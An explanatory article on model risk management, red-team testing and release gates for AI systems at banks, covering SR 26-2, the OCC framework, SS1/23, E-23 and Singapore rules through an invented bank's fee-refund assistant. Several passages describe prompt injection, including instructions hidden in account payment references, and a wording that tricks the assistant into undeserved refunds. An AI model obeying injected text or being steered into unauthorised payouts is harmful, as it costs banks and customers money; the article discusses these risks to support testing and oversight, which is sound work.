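# Model risk management and red-team release gates for AI in regulated sectors

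## What model risk management, red-teaming and release gates are

Model risk management (MRM) is the policies, people and checks an organisation uses to find, limit and monitor the harm that can come from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. Banks developed it for the formulas that score borrowers and price securities. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or do harm, so that its owner can find weaknesses before someone else exploits them. It comes from military exercises and computer security. Both practices inform the release gate, a point that a system may pass only when named people have accepted specified evidence. Banks, insurers and health organisations now face that decision for systems that write text and take actions, which did not exist when banks developed MRM.

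### Models and the risk of relying on them

People who write about AI call almost any trained system a model, but American bank supervisors have used the word more narrowly. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks), defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The standard example is a credit score, where a formula weighs income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability of default. Several other regimes define the word more widely. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, a February 2026 press release about a shared AI lexicon, lists inconsistent terminology among the obstacles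 to governing AI in finance.

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model's wrong or misused output. A model can contain an error. For example, a programmer drops a term from the formula that prices mortgages, and the bank lends too cheaply for a year. Staff can also misapply a sound model, such as by using a score fitted to salaried borrowers to assess the self-employed. The 2011 definition included reputational damage and poor strategy as well as financial loss, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced it, covers only adverse financial consequences.

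To manage this risk a bank keeps an inventory of its models, decides how much checking each one deserves and limits what staff may do with the output. The central check is validation, a critical examination of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The Federal Reserve and OCC divided it into three elements, which a credit score illustrates well:

- Evaluation of conceptual soundness: validators read how the developers chose their data and method, and judge whether the choices hold up.
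- Outcomes analysis: they compare the defaults that the score predicted with the defaults that followed.
- Ongoing monitoring: they check, while the score is in use, that borrowers and markets have not moved away from the conditions it assumes.

Validation does little good if nobody has to act on it, so supervisors speak of effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. Suppose the developers of a credit-card model used only data from years of low unemployment. The validator needs the skill to see the problem, a salary that does not depend on the launch, and enough authority to make the card business refit the model or rely on it less. The Federal Reserve and OCC say one sign of such authority is a record of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use.

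Banks commonly organise that independence in three lines. The first line builds and uses a system, the second oversees its risk, and the third is internal audit. In the card example, the card business and its modellers own the score, the risk department validates it, and auditors later check that the validation took place and that somebody dealt with the findings. An auditor who helped validate models should not audit the wider framework, since she would be judging her own work.

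### How the method grew up

The OCC issued examination guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and a bulletin focused on validation in 2000. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) traces model risk management as banks now practise it to the guidance that supervisors issued after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The main document came out on 4 April 2011. The Federal Reserve sent it to examiners under a covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), whose file number, SR 11-7, became the usual name for the whole approach.

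Earlier papers had focused on validation, and SR 11-7 added development, use, governance, documentation and the duties of the board. Its examples show that the agencies had in mind models for underwriting loans, valuing securities and calculating how much capital a bank needs. Their best-known example of a test concerns value-at-risk, a forecast of how much a trading desk might lose. The bank compares the forecast with the desk's actual profits and losses, looking for days when the loss exceeded the forecast and for clusters of such days. The test works because the forecast and the outcome are both numbers, and the outcome is known soon after the forecast is made.

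In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI but still uses the older terms "validation" and "effective challenge".

### An invented bank and its assistant

A fictitious US bank with $80 billion in assets wants a customer assistant that runs on a vendor's language model. The assistant will answer questions about fees, read the customer's account, and refund fees of up to $50 without human approval. The bank expects 40,000 conversations a month.

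This is generative AI, which produces text, images or code rather than a score or a class. Because the assistant can issue refunds, it is also an agent, an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as changing a record or paying money. That power can matter more than how advanced the technology is. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of a framework for bank examiners, relays an OCC example in which a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. In October 2026, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) cited unnamed sources who told Reuters that US regulators were asking banks what limits they place on their agents and how they could shut them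 down.

The bank will surround the language model with guardrails, which are filters or rules that block certain inputs, outputs or actions. One guardrail might stop any reply that contains another customer's account number. The $50 refund ceiling is also a guardrail if the bank enforces it in the payment software, which will then reject a $51 refund whatever the model writes. If the ceiling appears only in the model's instructions, the model may not follow it.

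### Why generative systems strain the older method

A credit-scoring model gives the same applicant the same score each time, but a language model usually chooses each piece of its reply partly at random, so one question can draw two different answers. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025) point out that this randomness can keep validators from reproducing an output exactly. It also makes any single test less reliable. If an AI assistant misstated a certain fee one time in twenty, a single try at that question would miss the fault 95% of the time, and ten independent tries would all miss it about 60% of the time. Customers add further variation because they can word the same request in any way they like.

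Scoring the answers is harder too. A default forecast can be checked against whether the borrower defaults, but no later event shows whether the assistant explained a monthly account fee well. Its explanation might give the right amount but a muddled reason, or be accurate but so curt that the customer phones the call centre anyway. Two good answers may also have few words in common. Someone has to decide what counts as good and apply that standard to a large amount of text, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues note takes either carefully designed measures or expensive human labelling. They also warn of subtle errors, where a generated passage captures the general trend but gets the details badly wrong, especially when it involves financial figures. A reviewer who checks only the general meaning will miss these errors.

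Banks have long bought models from vendors. Under 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, the vendor should supply evidence of how it developed and tested the product, and the bank should validate its own use of it. If the vendor keeps its code secret, the bank can rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others. With a large language model, far more is hidden from the bank. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to check the integrity of the training data, which run to petabytes, and vendors share few details of development. The product is also general, so a model bought to discuss fees can also offer an opinion on a customer's pension.

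Finally, the vendor may change the model after the bank has approved it. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading signal depends on a licensed language model. When the vendor upgrades the model, the fund's returns shift, but no alarm sounds because no single component has broken. The bank's assistant could change in the same way without anyone at the bank editing its code, and the test results on file would then be for a version that customers no longer use.

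Researchers disagree about how much the old method has to change. Bhattacharyya and colleagues keep the three elements of SR 11-7 and add tests to each, for example for invented facts and offensive language. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the method rests on the unstated assumption that a validated model stays stable between reviews, and that systems which keep retraining violate that assumption by design. Their argument applies most strongly to trading agents that keep learning in use. The fee assistant does not retrain itself, so the first approach fits it reasonably well, except when the vendor ships an update.

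### Red-teaming, from war games to chatbots

*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recounts that American military simulations during the Cold War used red for the enemy side and blue for the home side. IEEE Spectrum dates the start of the practice to the 1960s, in US government and military circles. Security specialists then adopted the term for people whom an organisation hires to break into its own buildings or networks, and the AI field took it from them. WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) reports that the US standards body NIST defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems.

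Red-teaming is relatively mature in cybersecurity, according to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*. The term covers more when it is applied to AI. TDWI's *AI Red-Teaming* (2026) describes the imagined opponent as anyone who might try to make the system behave badly, including people with no technical skill. CSET describes an event at which the failures ranged from a wrong answer on a mathematics problem to the exposure of a (fake) credit card number. Only the exposure resembles an attack, while the wrong answer is an ordinary error that a validator could have found. A bank therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim to have red-teamed a system until it knows what the testers tried.

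Prompt injection is a very common attack on language models, in which someone places text in a system's input so that it follows their instructions instead of its owner's. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. A customer might type such text into the chat. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *AI Threat Glossary* also defines an indirect form, in which the instructions are hidden in content that the model reads, such as a document, web page or email. The fee assistant could be exposed to this form because it reads customers' accounts, which contain payment references that somebody else may have written.

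Red-teaming also shows whether guardrails catch what they should. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg listed content risks specific to finance and ran existing open-source guardrails on test material collected through red-teaming. The guardrails missed most of the listed risks. The study covers investment firms and capital markets, so it gives no failure rate for a retail bank's assistant, but it gives reason to doubt that a filter built to detect insults and weapons talk will detect improper financial advice.

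### Why a release decision needs both

Validators check whether the system works for its purpose, while red-teamers check what someone can make it do. Validators try to match their test questions to the conversations the bank expects, so that the error rate they measure will hold when customers use the system. Red-teamers look for conversations that do damage, including ones an honest customer would be unlikely to start.

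Two hypothetical cases show what validators and red teams would each miss alone. In the first, a certain wording triggers an undeserved refund, and ordinary customers use it once in a million conversations. A random sample of 2,000 test conversations has about a 0.2% chance of including it, so the validation report would rightly be clean. At 40,000 conversations a month, customers would use the wording by accident roughly once in two years, but someone who knows it can use it as often as the system allows and share it with others. In the second case, an assistant withstands every attack but quotes the wrong fee in 2% of conversations. A red team looking for theft might report no findings, while 800 customers a month would get false information. Such errors can make a company legally liable as well as damage goodwill. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable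 for its chatbot.

Red-teaming therefore cannot replace other testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the same argument about AI in general, saying that people too often promote red-teaming as a cure for everything when it is a small part of a fuller set of tools. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a system is safe, since the next attacker may be more patient or better informed.

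At the release gate, the bank has to act on both sets of findings. SR 11-7 describes this step without using the term. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that if validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should allow its use only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them. The bank should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix. For the fee assistant, a tight constraint could mean launching it without the power to issue refunds, so that it answers questions while a member of staff approves each payment. Whoever signs at the gate also accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the controls are in place. Some risk will always remain because the system can word its answers in endless ways.

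## What US bank supervisors say about testing AI before release

No federal supervisory document specifies which tests a US bank should run before launching a generative AI system like the fee assistant. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, issued joint guidance on model risk that excludes generative AI. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers generative AI but sets no expectations for banks.

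### The interagency guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued the joint guidance on 17 April 2026 as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, contains the same guidance for the banks the OCC supervises.

The Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on the models banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC rescinded its own copies of both documents, along with the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

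The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it relies on many complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking. The invented bank, with $80 billion in assets, is well above that threshold.

The new definition of a model is narrower than the 2011 one. The method must now be "complex" and must apply statistical, economic or financial theory. The agencies dropped mathematical theory from the list. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. On that reading, the payment software that rejects any refund above $50 is not a model, even if the bank relies on it heavily.

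Validation still has three components: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The Federal Reserve and its partners give banks considerable flexibility in each. If a model's theory is hard to examine, validators can compare the model with others or use measures that help explain its output. Outcomes analysis can use tests the developers already ran, if validators review the results. A monitoring plan can include steps for dealing with problems before and after the bank approves the model. The rigor of validation should depend on the model's approach, use and materiality. Materiality combines the importance of the model's purpose with the amount of business that relies on its output.

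The tests the agencies list include running the model on data its developers held back and on data from another period, comparing alternative assumptions, and checking the quality of the inputs. These tests help show whether a model estimates well, but none involves an opponent trying to make it fail, and the agencies do not mention red-teaming.

US bank supervisors come closest to describing a release gate when they say that validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", though an urgent business need may justify using the model sooner. In that case, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people who rely on it about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For example, a bank facing a new kind of forged cheque might have a fraud score that its validators have only half examined. It could use the score to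 send suspicious cheques to staff, without letting it block payments, and compare the score's warnings with confirmed frauds every day until the validators finish.

### What happens to a bank that ignores the guidance

The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. According to a footnote, however, supervisors may still act on a violation of law, or on an unsafe or unsound practice, that results from poor management of model risk. For example, if a bank never validates the model behind its capital calculations, examiners will not criticize it merely for departing from the guidance. But if the model is wrong and leaves the bank short of capital, they can act on the danger to the bank.

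The value of that exception depends on what counts as unsafe or unsound. In August 2026 two of the three agencies, the OCC and FDIC, defined the term in a binding rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which took effect on 2 November. According to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026), an unsafe or unsound practice must now depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

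The rule also makes it harder for examiners to issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal finding that a bank must correct a problem. An MRA now requires either an actual violation of banking or banking-related law, or imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. Examiners can record lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank does not have to correct or show to its board. The OCC (2026) announced that the agencies would prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rulemaking but adopted comparable standards through its own guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026). Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, describes the result as shifting responsibility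 for managing risk from supervisors to banks.

This matters for release gates because a missing test report is, on its face, a gap in process and documentation. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), another of the law firm's client notes, adds that the mere possibility of a future legal violation cannot support an MRA. Before the assistant goes live, it has not misled or overpaid anyone, so an examiner who wanted an MRA at that point would have to argue that the bank's imprudence could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm.

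That argument would be difficult to make for the fee assistant. If all 40,000 monthly conversations ended in one undeserved $50 refund, the bank would lose $2 million a month, or $24 million a year, which is 0.03% of its assets. A real attack might involve a small fraction of those conversations. But attackers could also start many more, so losses could exceed that estimate unless the bank limits the number of refunds as well as their size. Even so, examiners have much less leverage over an untested assistant of this kind before launch than over one that has already broken the law.

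### Generative AI and the third footnote

The agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance in a footnote to the definition of a model. They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover. A bank is therefore still expected to have controls when it launches these systems, but it can decide which controls to use.

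SR 26-2 can cover some parts of a product and exclude others. Suppose the invented bank adds a conventional fraud score that rates each refund request before the assistant may pay it. The score is a non-generative model, so it falls within SR 26-2 if it is complex enough to meet the definition. The language model that writes the replies is excluded because it is generative, and the $50 ceiling is excluded because it is a fixed rule. Even an excellent validation report on the fraud score could therefore leave out whether a customer can talk the assistant into a refund.

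In April the agencies said they planned to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request seeks comments from the industry and the public and imposes no duties. In mid-November, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) listed the April guidance and more recent documents for examiners as regulatory background, but no such request. This suggests the agencies had not yet issued it, although an omission from a law firm's summary is weak evidence.

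### Whether harm to customers counts as model risk

Unlike the 2011 definition, the 2026 one limits model risk to "adverse financial consequences", but it does not specify whose. The agencies' examples suggest the bank's, since financial loss, errors in financial statements, and flawed financial and risk management decisions are mostly problems for the bank itself. Read literally, however, the definition could also cover a customer who pays a fee she did not owe.

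The August rule is more explicit about a related term, "harm to financial condition". Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026) reports that the term means financial losses or other damage to the institution's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. That definition does not govern "model risk" in SR 26-2, but it shows that two of the three agencies now think about harm mainly in terms of the bank's balance sheet and earnings.

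If the assistant misquoted a fee to 800 customers a month, as in the earlier example, and each error cost the customer $12, customers would lose $9,600 a month, a trivial amount for a bank of this size. Harm to customers fits the newer definition most easily once it costs the bank money through compensation, fines or lawsuits. A bank that based its test plan on the definition alone would give misquoted fees a low priority.

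A violation of banking-related law can support a matter requiring attention (MRA) without any finding of material financial harm, and the OCC's November framework treats false statements to customers as a compliance risk. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports the OCC's specific concern about hallucinations, or invented statements, on "fees, rates, account status, or policies", and links them to the US ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. The OCC's suggested safeguards include limiting what the system may state automatically and verifying its answers where the stakes are higher. If something still goes wrong, a bank may identify every affected customer, assess the harm to each and have someone independent confirm that it has put matters right. Independent confirmation would be hard if the bank had kept no record of what its assistant told customers.

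### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published the framework under Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order that autumn. The term covers everything the law formerly called artificial intelligence, including a simple chatbot that answers questions about fees, and does not imply that a system surpasses human ability.

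The OCC says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because Bulletin 2026-13 already covers other AI models. The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. For more consequential uses, a bank might restrict what the system does alone or arrange more independent validation. Examiners should look at how AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

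The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each come under two pillars. The examples in the right-hand column are for the invented bank and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | Components | Example for the fee assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | A written limit: questions about fees and the customer's own account, and refunds up to $50 |
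| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | An estimate of the damage from wrong fees and undeserved refunds |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Access only to the account of the customer in the chat |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | A named executive who receives error counts every month |
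| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | A tested switch that turns off refunds and sends customers to staff |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Test results that an auditor can trace to one version of the assistant |

The agencies excluded generative AI from the model risk guidance in April, but the OCC titled one of its November components "Model Risk Management Extensions". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to factors such as how quickly the system changes, how much its answers vary and how far it relies on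 a third party's model.

Release gates appear under governance, which Morrison Foerster reports may be supported by a complete inventory and by approval authority at "meaningful lifecycle gates". Its summary does not define those gates or specify who should hold the authority. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports the OCC's view that a use a bank approved for internal research may warrant additional review before it reaches customers or influences decisions. If the fee assistant began as a search tool for call-centre staff, for instance, its original approval would be a poor basis for releasing it to the public.

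Mayer Brown also reports that a bank may write down a system's boundaries in terms that someone can test. A red team can try to make a system break the rule "Never refunds more than $50, and never reads another customer's account", but "Assists customers with fees" is too vague to test. The OCC adds that examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. On this view, an assistant approved only to discuss fees would fail if it gave a customer sensible advice about her mortgage.

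The amount and independence of testing may depend on the materiality of the use. Greenberg Traurig's summary lists the methods that the OCC mentions under assurance, which are adversarial testing, subjective testing, red-team testing and the use of one language model to judge another's answers. The summary includes no number of attempts, no pass mark and no requirement to red-team before launch. It reports that the OCC highlights prompt injection, which a red team would likely try first on an assistant that reads outside text.

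Mayer Brown observes that nearly every suggestion in the framework is worded with "may" or "could". According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC has said that the framework establishes no supervisory expectations and that it does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The agency still expects all of a bank's activities to be safe, sound and lawful, whatever technology the bank uses.

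Law firms nevertheless advise banks to read it closely. Steptoe suggests that banks be ready to show how they approve, test, monitor and control their most consequential AI systems, with evidence that includes test results and incident records. The advice is reasonable because examiners with a list of sixteen topics will probably ask about them, though law firms do benefit from telling clients to prepare. A bank should have answers ready, but it is free to use its own methods.

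### State supervisors

The OCC wrote its framework for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. If the invented bank held a state charter, its state examiners would have a different document. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state banking regulators, issued its own AI supervisory framework in September 2026, two months before the OCC. Steptoe describes it as a risk-based approach for state examiners assessing financial institutions' AI activities. The firm says that the CSBS framework, like the federal documents, relies mostly on existing principles of risk management and compliance and adds no new requirements specific to AI.

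Individual states can give more detailed guidance. In a May 2026 advisory cited by Crowell & Moring, New York's Department of Financial Services noted that secure programming may include extra testing, validation and human oversight of AI-written code before a firm puts it into production. Because this advice concerns code written by AI, it would apply to the fee assistant only if the bank had used AI to write some of the assistant's software.

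### Should banks still validate generative systems?

Since the April guidance leaves the matter open, each bank has to decide whether its model validators should examine generative systems at all.

A cautious bank might include every generative AI system in its model inventory unless someone gives a good reason to leave it out. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' extended version of validation is consistent with this approach. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text, so its method is statistical even if customers see only words. Validators also already have the authority to delay a launch, and if a bank takes generative AI out of their review, there may be nobody else with both the skill and the authority to object. Including systems by default also saves the bank from arguing over definitions with every business unit that wants to avoid a review.

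Hundreds of small drafting tools could overwhelm a bank's validators if each needed full validation. SR 26-2 does not apply to these systems, but it suggests that a bank could list a tool in its inventory without validating it in full. For models that a bank considers immaterial, the agencies accept that risk management may consist of identifying them and watching for changes that would make them material.

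Critics of this approach argue that classical validation is the wrong tool, and the OCC's own view gives them some support. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports the OCC's view that conventional validation may be insufficient for systems that change often, produce varying outputs, or rely on a third party's model. Steptoe reports the same doubt about validation at a single point in time. A validation report on an outdated version could harm a bank if managers took "validated" to mean they could stop checking the system.

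One can also argue that supervisors need nothing new for AI, because telling a customer the wrong fee is a misstatement whether a clerk or a machine does it, and examiners already know how to investigate misstatements. Rules written for one technology can also become outdated within a year. The OCC takes a similar position when it tells examiners to fit AI into existing risk categories. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that the April guidance leaves bankers to resolve many concerns themselves, especially about agents. It cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That is nearly an elevenfold rise, but few people used generative AI in 2021, so the percentage is a poor measure of the risk to any one bank.

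The objections to classical validation seem to be good reasons for changing the tests and repeating them more often, but weaker reasons for exempting generative systems from review by the people whose job is to challenge them. The OCC calls the older principles instructive and suggests adapting them, which fits this reading. Existing examination powers may well be enough to deal with a bank that has harmed its customers, but they are a poor substitute for the bank's own testing before launch, because the MRA standard makes it hard for examiners to intervene before there has been a violation or a serious financial threat.

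### Whether a red-team gate is required

Neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework requires a bank to red-team an AI system before release. SR 26-2 does not cover generative systems, and neither document sets enforceable standards. Launching the fee assistant without a red-team exercise would not by itself break a rule or give examiners grounds for an MRA.

A bank also cannot fairly call a red-team release gate a federal supervisory expectation. In the framework that mentions red-team testing, the OCC says it is not setting any expectations. The law firms' summaries list red-team testing under assurance, but list approval at lifecycle gates under oversight. None of the firms reports that the OCC suggested holding back a launch until a red team has reported.

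The remaining reason to test is prudence, and its strength depends on what the system can do. A bank could reasonably skip this testing for a tool that helps staff draft internal memos. The case is stronger for the fee assistant, which talks to the public, reads account data and pays out money. Under the April guidance, the bank's own risk management should guide its controls for such systems, and the OCC has named prompt injection among the risks that examiners may raise. If an examiner asks how the assistant behaves when a customer tries to trick it into a refund, the bank will need test results to give a convincing answer.

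## Rules for banks in other countries and for insurers

Supervisors in Britain, Canada and Singapore include generative AI in their guidance, but the American agencies left it out of SR 26-2. British and Canadian supervisors expect an independent check before a model is used, and EU law will require testing before release for certain uses. None of these authorities clearly obliges a bank to red-team an assistant like the invented bank's. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note, describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. The approaches differ in scope and legal force, but the authorities ask for much the same evidence.

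### The United Kingdom

The main British document is SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). It comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models. It does not cover insurers, credit unions or UK branches of foreign banks, although the PRA suggests that branches and banks without that permission may find the principles useful.

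If the invented American bank opened a London branch, SS1/23 would not apply to its fee assistant. A London subsidiary would fall under SS1/23 only if it had permission to use internal capital models. This is an odd way to decide which banks must check a chatbot, because how a bank calculates its capital has little to do with what it tells customers about fees.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) does not mention generative AI, but its definition of a model is broad enough to include it. The definition covers quantitative methods and systems that use statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to produce an output from input data. Inputs and outputs may be qualitative, so a language model fits because its method is statistical, even though it produces text. The web page for *SS1/23* adds that the principles apply "regardless of technology" and cover vendor models.

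Firms are still working out how SS1/23 applies to generative models, to prompts (the written instructions a model receives) and to retrieval layers (software that finds documents for the model to read). The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of these questions. If an assistant's prompt is part of the model, a product manager who rewrites one sentence of it may have made a model change that someone needs to review.

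The PRA also pays more attention to fixed rules than the American guidance does. It expects banks to have documented controls over them, and asks banks to consider applying model risk management to rules that are complex and materially affect business decisions. The $50 refund ceiling is simple, but the bank would still need to document controls such as who may raise it.

Every model should have an independent review whose depth depends on the model's risk tier. Validators recommend whether to approve the model, and a separate committee or individual decides. The validators should not have helped build the model or have any stake in the decision. The PRA treats the use of an unvalidated or unapproved model as an exception. For material models, an exception should be temporary and have senior management's support, and the bank should adjust the model's output to allow for the uncertainty.

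That last condition is hard to apply to generative AI. A bank can add 10% to an estimated loss, but it can't make a similar adjustment to a paragraph about overdraft fees. The closest equivalent is probably to restrict how the AI is used, such as by having staff approve refunds. The PRA also recommends restrictions when validators find serious deficiencies.

SS1/23 does not mention red-teaming or adversarial testing. It says developers should test a model under plausible scenarios and vary its inputs to find the conditions under which it stops performing acceptably. For a mortgage model, they might double the unemployment rate. Like the tests in SR 26-2, these do not involve an adversary.

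The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) states no penalty for ignoring SS1/23. It relies partly on requiring each bank to give overall responsibility for model risk management to a senior manager whom regulators can hold to account. The bank must also assess itself against the principles at least once a year and provide the results if the PRA asks. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, describes SS1/23 as a current expectation "with enforcement bite". However, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a set of minor amendments made in April, clarified that meeting SS1/23 is not a condition for permission to use internal capital models. A bank that first receives this permission has 12 months to meet SS1/23.

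More detailed British rules for AI do not seem imminent. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) records two meetings with 21 firms about applying SS1/23 to AI. The Bank of England (2026) summarised other roundtables, where several participants said the traditional approach to validation would be unsustainable in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank, wrote to the Chancellor that most roundtable participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific guidance or rules. Both opinions suit firms that would prefer less validation and fewer rules, but the doubt about validation deserves more weight because the OCC has independently expressed a similar one.

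### Canada

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) will apply to all of them from 1 May 2027, including the Canadian branches of foreign banks and insurers. A Toronto branch of the invented bank would therefore fall under E-23, even though its London branch would be outside SS1/23.

OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI and machine learning, that processes input data to generate results. Deeth Williams Wall, a law firm, notes that the previous version covered only models that generate quantitative estimates. OSFI adopts an international definition of AI in which outputs include "content" as well as predictions and decisions, though it does not name generative AI. The fee assistant would qualify because its replies to customers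 are content.

OSFI comes close to describing a release gate. A reviewer independent of the developers examines the model's purpose, data, limitations and performance, then recommends whether to approve it. The approver decides whether the model is suitable for production (live use) and confirms its risk rating. OSFI allows approval despite known weaknesses if other controls compensate for them, or if those responsible for the model justify using it anyway.

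OSFI says the components of a model's life are "not necessarily sequential". It also lets a bank exempt models with negligible risk from the full process if the bank approves and tracks the exemptions. The fee assistant would probably not qualify, because autonomy and effects on customers both count towards a model's rating, and the assistant pays refunds without human approval.

OSFI also expects tests showing that the model works in its live environment and, where applicable, an assessment of related risks such as cybersecurity before deployment. A good cybersecurity assessment of the assistant would consider prompt injection, and the most direct way to assess that risk is to attempt an injection. But OSFI does not mention red-teaming in E-23, and a bank could try to meet the expectation with a design review. OSFI also states no penalty, so it would choose how to respond to a bank that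 ignored E-23, using its ordinary supervisory powers.

### Singapore

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued final guidelines on AI risk management. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, The Business Times reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. These include generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

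The guidelines take effect in two stages. From 7 October 2027, institutions should have board oversight, an inventory of their AI and a method for assessing its risks. The second stage, due by 7 October 2028, covers controls over the AI life cycle. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, a Chinese-language report, lists evaluation and testing, cybersecurity and human oversight among these controls. Institutions therefore have a year after the inventory deadline to meet the testing expectations. This order is sensible for a bank with hundreds of unrecorded tools, but it gives weak protection to customers of a system launched during that year.

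MAS counts harm to customers directly when deciding how much control a system needs. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, basic policies are enough if poor performance is unlikely to have a material adverse effect on the institution, its customers or other stakeholders. Examples include proofreading emails and summarising internal meeting notes. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for stricter controls. The fee assistant falls between these examples, but a bank could not put it in the lowest category just because wrong fees cost the bank little.

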